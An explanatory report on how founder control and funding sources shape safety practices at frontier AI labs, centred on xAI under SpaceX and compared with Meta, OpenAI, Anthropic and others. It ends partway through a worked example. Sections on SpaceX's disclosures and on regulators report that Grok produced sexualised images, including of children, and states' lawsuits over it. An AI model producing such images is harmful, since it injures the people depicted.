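# AI labs controlled by a single founder: funding, pressure and safety discipline

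## Frontier labs, their owners and their safety documents

An AI lab, a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence, is founder-controlled when one founder has enough shareholder or board votes to win any decision and block their own removal. Elon Musk has this control at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Nobody has it at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, or at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Opinions differ on how such control affects safety. The founder can hold back a dangerous model even if investors complain about lost revenue, but can also release one over the objections of everyone else at the company.

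### What the money is for

A frontier lab is a company that trains, or exists to train, AI models near the limit of current capability. A model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train one, the lab runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, changing the numbers until the model is good at predicting a very large body of text, code and images. Staff then train the model further so that it follows instructions, test it, and sell access to it. The lab has to build or rent the data centres before it knows how good the model will be, and it is already spending on the next model by the time customers are paying for this one.

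Even a lab with many customers can spend more than it earns. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 27 times its nine-month revenue, and $69.8 billion of it is due within a year.

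The imbalance is plainer at xAI, which has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. If the share prospectus extracts in *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) are accurate, SpaceX's capital spending on its AI segment was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times that on rockets and satellite internet combined. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports revenue of $4.69 billion for the whole company in the same quarter.

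Younger labs often have no product to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research labs founded within two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

Very few individuals could pay such bills alone, so most labs look for outside money, some of which comes from their own suppliers. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Investors usually receive shares in return, and shares normally carry votes.

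### Shares, votes and boards

A share gives its holder two separate kinds of rights, cash-flow rights and voting rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on money. Someone with 5% of the shares collects 5% of whatever the company pays out to its owners and bears 5% of any fall in its value. Voting rights give the holder a say when shareholders vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A founder with most of the votes chooses the directors, and so in practice decides whether anybody can dismiss the founder.

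When every share carries one vote, a shareholder's percentage of the votes equals their percentage of the company. With dual-class shares, the two can differ because one class carries more votes per share than the other. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founder holds 20 with ten votes each, and the other 80 carry one vote each. The founder owns 20% of the company but has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. The difference, about 51 percentage points here, is called the wedge.

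If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs only a little over one eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, to outvote everybody else. Suppose the founder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares. If the company sells 80 new one-vote shares to outsiders, the founder's stake drops from 20% to 11%, but the founder still casts 200 of 360 votes, or 56%. The company would have to sell 120 new shares in total before the other shareholders had as many votes as the founder. In a founder-led round, outside investors supply the money and the founder keeps control, usually through shares with extra votes like these.

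A founder can also gain control through the board, without a majority of the shares. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, discussed reported terms for Thinking Machines Lab that would give Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With four other directors, she would cast five votes out of nine. Nnamdi Okike, an investor at 645 Ventures, objected that a board exists to govern major corporate decisions, such as when to sell the company, and that the other directors have no real role in those decisions if one founder wins every vote.

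Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has most of the voting power, from some of its rules on independent directors. SpaceX announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would use those exemptions, with Musk holding about 82% of the votes. Anthropic is also a controlled company, although no single person controls it, so the status alone does not identify a controlling founder.

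### What a lab publishes about safety

Outsiders cannot watch a lab test its models. Most of what they know comes from two kinds of document that the lab writes itself.

A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's published report on one model's testing and risks. In a full card, the developer describes what the model can do, outlines how it trained the model, and reports tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Other tests examine how easily users can get the model to answer requests it should refuse, and whether it deceives the people who work with it. The developer usually also lists its safeguards, says whether anyone outside the company took part in the testing, and explains why it judged the model fit for release.

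A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for all its models. In it, the developer commits in advance to testing for certain risks, sets capability thresholds, and says what it will do when a model crosses one. It might tighten security, restrict who can use the model, or withhold the model until better safeguards exist. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers can compare the commitments in a framework with the measurements in a model's card.

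Without a model card, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab skipped safety tests or ran them and kept the results private. Researchers have no figures to compare with their own, and businesses that build on the model do not learn about weaknesses the developer may already have found. A card published weeks after the release comes too late for people who used the model in the meantime. Without a safety framework, the developer can look at the test results before deciding what counts as too dangerous.

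A card does not guarantee that a model is safe, because the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. A model with a long card can still be poorly protected. A missing card shows that the lab did not publish one, but it is weak evidence about what happened inside the lab.

Safety discipline needs a definition that outsiders can apply. Here it means testing a model before release, publishing the results, and delaying or withdrawing the model when the results warrant it. Speeches about the dangers of AI and the size of a safety team do not count. Publication is the easiest to check. Outsiders can see testing only when the lab or an outside tester publishes something. Delay is the hardest to check, because a lab that shelves a model without announcing it leaves no public trace, and a lab that has never released anything gives outsiders almost nothing to judge.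 The public record therefore probably undercounts caution, whoever owns the lab.

Tests take staff and time, publication can embarrass the company, and a delay gives rivals a chance to sell first. Someone needs the authority to order these steps when colleagues or investors object, and someone else may need the authority to insist on them when the person in charge is reluctant.

### Funding and control are separate questions

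The founder who controls a lab sometimes also funds it, but the money can come from large investors who have little say in its decisions. At the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported from the company's prospectus that its strategic partners have only minimal voting rights.

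A lab has single-backer funding when its capital comes mainly from one person or from companies that person controls. The table sorts seven labs by whether they have such a backer and whether they have a controlling founder.

| | Controlling founder | No controlling founder |
|---|---|---|
| **One main backer** | **DeepSeek:** Liang Wenfeng controls it, and his hedge fund High-Flyer paid for it.<br>**Meta:** Zuckerberg has most of the votes, and the company's profits pay for the lab. | None of the seven |
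| **Many backers** | **xAI:** outsiders bought into its funding rounds and later into SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes.<br>**Safe Superintelligence:** outside investors supplied billions, and founder Ilya Sutskever appears to have control.<br>**Thinking Machines:** outside investors supplied $2 billion, and Murati reportedly outvotes the rest of the board. | **OpenAI:** Microsoft and many others invested, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.<br>**Anthropic:** technology companies and the public invested, and seven founders share their votes with one another and power with a trust. |

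The combination in the empty cell is possible. For example, a large corporation could fund a subsidiary and keep the power to dismiss the founder who runs it.

Several of the placements need explaining. xAI is still funded largely with other people's money, although on a literal reading of the definition Musk is its single backer, because its capital now comes from SpaceX, which he controls. SpaceX could not have paid for xAI out of its earnings. It lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported, and in June it raised $75 billion by persuading investors to buy its shares.

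Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is similarly hard to place. According to Singh, who cites The Economist, Nvidia supplied $5 billion of the $8 billion SSI has reportedly raised, so most of its capital came from one company. SSI is in the lower row because Nvidia is a listed company with many owners and does not belong to Sutskever. Its column is less certain because SSI is private and has not disclosed who holds its votes. That placement is based on Sutskever's position as founder and chief executive.

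OpenAI is easier to classify as a lab without a controlling founder. In November 2023 its directors dismissed Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive. He returned within days, but a board could not have dismissed a controlling founder against his will.

Anthropic comes closer to founder control than its cell suggests. Its seven co-founders vote through a joint company, Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder also owns about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A stock, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which adds 1.6% of the votes. Together they have roughly 61% of the votes, so public investors cannot outvote them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to use the joint share, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has only one of those seven votes. KSL's *Who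 controls powerful AI?* explains that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes cover the remaining directors and shareholder proposals. Arguments about freedom from investors therefore apply to Anthropic much as they apply to xAI, but arguments about one person's unchecked judgement do not.

Meta is the hardest to classify. In April 2026 Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each against one for Class A, giving him 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The share counts in the same filing put his stake in the company at about 13.5%, roughly 47 percentage points below his share of the votes. Meta earned $83.28 billion from operations in 2025, on revenue of $200.97 billion, so it can fund a frontier lab from its own earnings without needing venture investors to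 approve another round.

Meta's profits belong to all its shareholders, however. Of every $100 Meta spends on AI, Zuckerberg's share is about $13.50 and the rest is other people's money, so he is not a backer in the way that a founder spending a personal fortune is. Meta still belongs in the upper row because he controls the company that supplies the capital, and the other owners cannot refuse the next payment. They can sell their shares, and the price may fall, but Meta will still get cash from its customers.

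The other owners can also vote, but with little effect. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal about the dual-class structure. The board opposed it, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that the board already provides independent oversight. The proposal won 26.5% of the votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a corporate-governance newsletter. Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion Class A and 342 million Class B shares at the meeting. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, those totals imply that at least about 78% of the other votes present supported it.

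## Who has paid for xAI and who controls it

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and controls it, but most of the money with a known source came from others. Investment funds and chipmakers invested directly in xAI, and lenders and public investors later funded SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Since the summer of 2026, a growing share of the money has come from customers, two of which compete with xAI.

### Where the money came from

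xAI closed its last funding round as a separate company in January 2026. xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target, and named eight investors. Six were investment firms or state-backed funds: Valor Equity Partners, StepStone, Fidelity, Baron Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The other two were Nvidia and the investment arm of the networking equipment maker Cisco. Musk was not among the eight, but xAI said there were other investors that it did not name.

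Tesla, the carmaker that Musk runs, also invested. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts its contribution at about $2 billion, a tenth of the round. That money belonged to all of Tesla's shareholders. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had planned to invest up to $2 billion, and that xAI did not disclose what each investor paid or how much of the total was debt. It is not known who supplied the remaining money, at least $16 billion, and some of it may have come from Musk.

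xAI's funding in earlier years is harder to separate out, because SpaceX's share prospectus combines the accounts of SpaceX, xAI and the social network X as if they had been one company since 2023. From 2023 to 2025, the three together took in $38.6 billion more from investors and lenders than they paid back. That total would leave out any money SpaceX put into xAI before buying it, because combined accounts cancel payments between the companies they cover. It would include any personal investment by Musk, but wouldn't show it separately from other investors' money.

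| Date | Amount | Who supplied it | Part traceable to Musk or his companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | $38.6 billion net, for xAI, X and SpaceX together | Investors and lenders | Unknown |
| January 2026 | $20 billion, xAI's last separate round | The eight named investors, Tesla and others | About $2 billion from Tesla; Musk's own part unknown |
| Outstanding at 31 March 2026 | $29.1 billion of SpaceX debt | Lenders | None identified |
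| June 2026 | $86.3 billion from SpaceX's flotation, before costs | Buyers of new shares | None expected |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Part of the $20 billion may have arrived in 2025, for example, and SpaceX may have taken on some of the debt before 2026.

The debt was mainly a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that SpaceX must repay or extend by September 2027. Another $9.1 billion of debt included obligations for AI equipment that the company had sold and rented back on terms that accountants treat as borrowing. SpaceX later announced that the banks handling the IPO had bought all the extra shares they had an option on, which added about $11 billion to the initial $75 billion. The prospectus figures assumed that no director, officer or existing shareholder would buy new shares. The company planned to spend the proceeds on AI computing, launch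 sites and satellites, but did not set an amount for each.

### The two mergers

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025. Musk already controlled both companies. The purchase gave xAI ownership of a large supply of text, since Grok's development relies partly on what people post on X, and it mixed the finances of a social network with those of an AI lab.

SpaceX still reports xAI and X together as its AI unit, so the unit's losses don't measure what Grok costs. In 2023 the unit had an operating loss of $4.0 billion and spent less than $0.5 billion on buildings and equipment. Most of the loss presumably came from X, since xAI was new that year. Before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, the unit went from a $1.2 billion profit in 2023 to a $1.2 billion loss in 2025, as AI costs overtook whatever X was earning.

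In the second merger, on 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares. Sacra cites a Reuters report that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, with 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. xAI's owners therefore received about a fifth of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion. The price was $20 billion above the valuation in xAI's funding round a month earlier.

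The exchange itself brought no new cash into xAI, but a higher price for xAI left anyone who owned only SpaceX shares with a smaller stake in SpaceX. Musk was on both sides of the deal and would have gained from a high price if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX.

### Which company supported which

Propping is when a controlling owner uses one company's resources to support another company they control. *Propping and Tunneling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) uses the word more narrowly, for when owners spend private funds to help a struggling company, which benefits its other shareholders. Tunnelling is the opposite, when the owner takes resources out of a company at the other shareholders' expense. A single deal between two companies can be propping for the company that receives the resources and tunnelling for the company that provides them.

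SpaceX's support for xAI fits the broader definition. In 2025 the rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion, but the AI unit lost $6.4 billion, leaving the combined group with a loss of $2.6 billion. The companies were still separate then, so these figures show what SpaceX's shareholders took on in the merger, not a payment SpaceX made that year.

After the merger, SpaceX began paying xAI's costs directly. The combined company's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the flotation then replenished it. Outside investors bought shares in a company with a profitable satellite-internet business, Starlink, and much of their money could go to AI data centres.

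Spending rose further after the shares began trading. Fortune (2026) reported in August that AI accounted for $15.8 billion of SpaceX's $18.4 billion of capital spending in the second quarter, when the whole company lost $541 million. Sriram (2026) covers the third quarter in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, and onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026) gives the AI unit's operating results for both quarters.

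| Period | AI unit's operating result | AI unit's capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −$4.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | −$1.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +$0.4 billion | $16.4 billion |

The unit spent about $40 billion on buildings and equipment in nine months of 2026, more than twice what it spent in the previous three years combined.

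The unit's small profit in the third quarter makes it harder to argue that SpaceX is propping it up. Its revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), to $7.6 billion in the third. That was more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and it helped the company make a net profit of $4.4 billion. Shareholders who gave up a fifth of SpaceX for xAI may turn out to have made a good deal.

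Sriram attributes that revenue mainly to renting out data centres to other developers, including Anthropic, Google and the smaller Reflection AI, rather than to Grok. Axios reported from the prospectus that Anthropic's contract alone is worth $1.25 billion a month. Sacra estimates that xAI's own products, excluding X's advertising, were bringing in about $500 million a year at the end of 2025. xAI therefore now gets part of its funding from its competitors. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that some of these customers may themselves depend on outside capital to pay.

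SpaceX's rental income does not yet cover its construction costs. The company spent $10.0 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, an analysis by the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown. It still had $51.0 billion of cash after subtracting its debts. The same analysis puts company guidance for fourth-quarter capital spending at $35–40 billion, although Sriram wrote that SpaceX expected spending to stay near its third-quarter level.

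Tesla may also become more closely involved. It was already working with SpaceX on two projects, Macrohard and Terafab, but the companies had not settled the financial terms when SpaceX filed its prospectus. Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* reports that in October 2026 Musk told investors both companies had formed special committees to consider a merger. These are groups of directors who judge a deal on a company's behalf when others in charge have a conflict of interest. Musk called the merger a good idea but said that he could not join the committees' discussions and that shareholders would have to approve any deal. A merger would make Tesla's resources available to xAI as well.

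Support for xAI is not guaranteed to continue. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to own businesses that compete with SpaceX and to take new opportunities to his other companies.

### Musk's votes and his share of the money

Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the company went public, according to Axios. SpaceX calculated that he would have 82.3% afterwards if the banks fully used their option to buy extra shares, which they did. Selling 639 million new shares therefore reduced his voting power by less than three percentage points.

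The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk held about 850 million Class A shares and 5.2 billion Class B shares, excluding unexercised options. That is roughly 92% of Class B and 46% of all shares.

He keeps one billion of these shares only if SpaceX meets a series of market-value targets and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Another 302 million depend on SpaceX meeting further market-value targets and building very large data centres away from Earth. He can vote these conditional shares in the meantime, and they carry about a fifth of all votes in the company. Without them he would own about 40% of the shares and cast about 78% of the votes.

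Musk holds between 40% and 46% of the cash-flow rights, depending on whether the conditional shares count. The gap between his voting rights and his cash-flow rights is 36 to 42 percentage points, somewhat less than Zuckerberg's 47 at Meta. Musk also bears a much larger share of his company's spending than Zuckerberg, who owns about 13.5% of Meta. Musk does not pay for xAI alone, but he bears a large part of its losses, which may affect how he makes decisions about it.

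### Who could remove him

Only a vote of Class B shareholders can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive. He holds about 92% of that class, so the vote cannot pass without his support. The other directors cannot fire him the way OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

Sales of more Class A shares could eventually end Musk's overall majority of the votes, but not his control of the board. Class B shareholders separately elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk therefore chooses most of the board while he holds most of the Class B shares.

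Musk could lose control by selling his own shares. Most Class B shares turn into Class A when their owner transfers them, with exceptions for some family members and related entities. If he no longer held most of the remaining Class B shares, whoever did could choose most of the board.

Investors had notice of these terms. Before SpaceX published its prospectus, CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to the rules described in press reports. Fortune (2026) found in May that the published prospectus contained every provision they had criticised.

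### What other shareholders can do

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes bring a derivative lawsuit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf for harm done to it. At SpaceX, only a person or group with at least 3% of the shares can do this. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the IPO price, so even a large pension fund would probably need other shareholders to join it.

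A shareholder who reaches court faces a legal presumption that the directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To overcome it, the shareholder must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A shareholder would therefore find it very hard to challenge an honest but careless decision to release a model.

SpaceX also bars shareholders from pooling their claims in a class action. They must bring disputes individually or on the company's behalf, go first to a specialised business court in Texas, and give up any right to a jury. If another court refuses to send a case there, the dispute generally goes to arbitration. A federal court upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX acknowledged that courts might refuse to enforce parts of its rules.

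Putting a proposal to a shareholder vote is also difficult. The proposer must hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so nobody can meet the 67% requirement without asking Musk for support. A proposal like the one on Meta's dual-class structure might never reach a vote at SpaceX.

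### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

A company selling shares in the United States has to describe the main risks to its business, and SpaceX's warnings about Grok are unusually direct. The company acknowledged that the chatbot's "Spicy" mode for generating images and "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations carry heightened risks. It listed explicit content, misinformation, sexual or exploitative images of people who had not consented, and material that users might find abusive or discriminatory.

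It also disclosed that authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual sexual images, including images of children. Regulators had already cut off its access to certain markets. New laws could force it to change or withdraw the less restricted modes, and Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores if it broke their rules.

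These warnings are evidence that SpaceX's management knew about the risks by the time it sold shares to the public. They describe for investors how a product might cost the company money but give no test results, so they do not replace a system card. SpaceX added that it had not finished setting up the management team, controls and procedures its AI unit needed after the merger. Those could include safety procedures, though the company did not mention them specifically.

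### xAI's place in the funding table

xAI has had a controlling founder since it began. SpaceX combined the three companies' accounts back to 2023 on the grounds that the same person controlled them all. The source of the money is less certain for the early period.

In 2023 xAI may have had one main backer. Even with X included, the AI unit spent only $463 million on buildings and equipment that year, which Musk could have paid himself. The popular description of xAI is most plausible for this period, but the combined accounts cannot confirm it.

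By 2025 xAI was almost certainly one of the labs with a controlling founder and many backers. The unit's capital spending had reached $12.7 billion, and the combined group took in $26.4 billion from investors and lenders, net of repayments. When xAI announced its January 2026 funding round, it thanked Nvidia and Cisco for their continued support, which suggests that both were already involved.

xAI was still in that cell in late 2026, although its backers were now SpaceX's shareholders, lenders and computing customers. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months, but thinks that on an optimistic view it could fund itself by 2028. xAI would then be like Meta's lab, controlled by a founder and funded by a profitable parent company.

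## Where pressure on a lab comes from when nobody can remove the founder

Musk and Zuckerberg cannot lose a shareholder vote, but they still need customers, chips, engineers and government permission to operate. A lab's pressure regime is the set of people and institutions that can reward or punish its decisions, and how strongly each can do so. Voting control almost completely removes shareholders' power to replace the founder, but leaves most of the other pressures in place. Those pressures don't always favour safety, since a customer or an investor may want a model sooner.

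### Shareholders

When a company's shares are spread among many owners, unhappy shareholders rarely have to vote out the board, because a chief executive who expects to lose a vote will usually change course first. A controlling founder doesn't have this reason to change course, because the other shareholders can't outvote them.

Large investors can still protest. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association whose members include pension funds, wants companies to end extra voting rights within seven years of going public, unless each class of shareholder votes to keep them. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) objected that Musk's ten-vote shares have no end date. CII also tracks directors who approve such structures, but its members don't have enough votes to remove SpaceX's directors.

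Investors can also refuse to put in more money, and even a founder with 82% of the votes cannot force a pension fund to buy new shares. If a lab needs to raise money every year, investors can attach conditions to their investment, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. They lose that leverage when the lab has plenty of cash, as Meta and SpaceX do, or when investors offer more than it asked for, as they did in xAI's last funding round as a separate company.

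An investor who withholds money also punishes the whole company for a bad release decision and leaves the person who made it in charge, whereas shareholders with a majority of votes can replace that person.

Shareholders can also sell their shares, which TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026) calls their final lever. A sale to another investor takes no cash out of the company, but if enough shareholders sell, the share price falls. The company then raises less from each new share it issues, and the founder and employees paid in shares become poorer. Musk, who owns more than 40% of SpaceX, would lose more than anyone else.

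### The soft budget constraint

A threat to withhold money works only if the people running the lab believe it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied what happens when managers doubt such threats, starting with loss-making firms in socialist economies. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must live within its earnings, and a soft one if somebody else, typically a government, will cover the excess through help such as a subsidy, a tax exemption or easy credit. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) treats softness as a matter of degree. The more likely a rescue seems, the softer the constraint and the less the firm responds to prices.

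Rescuers often pay because, by then, refusing would cost them more. Suppose a backer has spent $10 billion on a data centre, and the builder asks for another $2 billion to finish it, after which it will be worth $5 billion. The backer would not have started the project knowing the full cost, but the $10 billion is gone, and paying $2 billion for something worth $5 billion is better than walking away. A builder who foresees this has little reason to control costs. The backer would therefore gain from a binding promise never to pay more, but would have good reason to break an ordinary promise later. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares research on such cases with work on other problems of commitment over time.

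A founder with several companies can ease the financial pressure on one of them by funding it through the others. If xAI's managers expect Musk to find them money through SpaceX or Tesla whatever happens, they have less reason to fear a quarter of poor sales. This could improve safety, because the lab doesn't have to rush out a model to pay its bills, or weaken it, because the lab has less to fear if a careless release drives customers away.

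SpaceX's purchase of xAI looks like a rescue, but Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, argued that a budget constraint becomes soft when people come to expect bailouts, not because of a single bailout. It is unclear how soft xAI's constraint is, because outsiders cannot see what its managers expect.

One episode at xAI suggests that costs still matter when nobody can remove the founder. Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own cloud computer, grew from under 100,000 daily users in early September 2026 to more than 600,000 by late October. xAI then cut how much subscribers could use it. Musk explained on 1 November that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). Musk would have had less reason to restrict his fastest-growing product if he could have counted on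 unlimited funding.

### Lenders

Lenders have no votes in any company, so a founder's voting control takes nothing from them, and they rely on contracts instead. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, point to two protections that minority shareholders lack. One is priority, meaning the company must pay its lenders before its owners receive anything. The other is the covenant, a promise in the loan contract that limits what the borrower may do, for example by capping further debt. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can usually demand early repayment. Bebchuk and his co-authors also suggest that a controlling shareholder might borrow just to signal a willingness to accept limits.

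Lenders also have more reason than shareholders to dislike a gamble. They earn the same interest if a risky release succeeds, but may not get their money back if it ends in ruinous lawsuits. However, they care about harm to the public only when it threatens repayment. The banks can propose new terms when SpaceX's bridge loan falls due in September 2027, but SpaceX has so much cash that it doesn't have to accept them.

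### Customers and chip suppliers

Customers can leave a lab no matter who controls it. A bank that wants to build on a lab's model can ask for a system card before signing a contract, and the lab will take the request seriously if the contract is large enough.

xAI's largest customers, however, rent its computers and do not need Grok at all. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's arrangements are worth about $3.1 billion a month, well above the $1.25 billion in SpaceX's prospectus. A filing in June put Google's payments at $920 million a month from October 2026, and either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December. Google could in principle demand safer practices at xAI as a condition of staying. It would then be using its bargaining power to improve a competitor's product, and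 risking computing capacity that it wants.

The rent also changes xAI's own incentives. According to the same report, Musk renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August 2026, and he puts revenue per chip ahead of scores on AI benchmarks. A lab that can earn billions without releasing anything is under less pressure to release early. But safety testing becomes more expensive, because a chip running tests earns no rent.

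Chip suppliers have power over every lab when chips are scarce, since they decide who receives them first. They can also invest in labs, as Nvidia has in xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Its investment in Safe Superintelligence was much larger relative to the lab's funds. A founder's voting control can't stop a supplier from selling its chips elsewhere. But Nvidia earns more when labs train more models, so it has little commercial reason to make caution a condition of supply.

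### Staff

AI researchers are hard to replace and can quickly find other work. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, most employees threatened to resign unless he came back. Their pressure worked because the board could reverse its decision. It also helped the chief executive, so staff power does not always restrain the person in charge.

Employees of a founder-controlled lab can resign or go public, but no one inside the company can overrule the founder if he rejects their advice, and he can dismiss them. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, alleges in a California lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays his claim that he repeatedly criticised xAI for failing to put safety first while developing Grok. He says he worried in particular that Grok might incite discrimination and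 help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The report gives only Kim's side, as xAI and SpaceX had not commented when it appeared. Kim sued nine months after he left, so even if he wins on every claim, the ruling will come too late to affect the releases he objected to.

### Courts and regulators

The law professor Ann Lipton told TechCrunch that until a few years ago, courts in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, were scrutinizing controlled companies more and more closely. Founders who took extra votes therefore faced extra oversight, which gave shareholders with weak votes some protection. SpaceX, however, is a Texas company with strict limits on shareholder suits, and Lipton expects that in most cases "There isn't going to be a lawsuit".

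Public authorities can sue a lab regardless of who owns it. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued xAI over sexualised images that Grok makes, including images of children. 444's *Két amerikai tagállam beperelte Musk cégét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, says the states argue that the company misleads customers by calling Grok safe. xAI replied that it had strengthened its filters and was working with the police. If a state wins such a case, a court can order changes that a shareholder majority could not force on Musk.

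A regulator can even force a founder to give up a position. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, charged Musk with misleading investors about a plan to take Tesla private. He paid $20 million to settle and stepped down as Tesla's chairman, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

A lab may face weaker legal pressure if a government considers it essential. The civil-rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI over pollution from gas turbines at a data centre in the Memphis area. *xai*, a collection of posts by Bode and Masnick on the technology site Techdirt, describes a June 2026 filing in which the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. The department argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because xAI's technology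 supports military operations.

### The founder's own aims

When nobody can dismiss the founder, much more depends on what the founder wants. Goshen and Hamdani's *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) explains sympathetically why founders insist on control. They define an idiosyncratic vision as a founder's sincere belief that a strategy will earn more than the market return, even though outsiders cannot verify it. In their account, control protects the founder from investors who lose patience halfway.

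Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company and wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually closed the firm. The investors in his second company replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and produced the car Ford had designed. Ford kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that Cadillac also succeeded, so the story doesn't prove the investors wrong, although it has an obvious appeal for anyone who hopes a founder will hold back an unfinished AI model.

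Goshen and Hamdani distinguish a founder's idiosyncratic vision, which benefits every shareholder in proportion to their stake if it succeeds, from private benefits such as pride, fame or political power, which only the founder enjoys. Pursuing safety can be either. It is an idiosyncratic vision if the founder thinks a reputation for safety will win customers. But a founder who delays a model to protect strangers, and expects to lose money by it, is spending the other shareholders' money on something he personally values.

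Musk also seems to value being early. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports his argument that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore could make no sense of his reason. Yet on a Tesla earnings call in July 2025, Musk said he did not want so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", although he has that much control at SpaceX.

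### A worked example of delaying a release

An example with invented figures shows how these motives interact with a founder's stake. Suppose a lab has finished a model and its testers want three more months. Waiting would cost the company $300 million in lost sales and avoid $500 million of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's cost multiplied by its probability. If it didn't wait, the company would bear $100 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the other $400 million.

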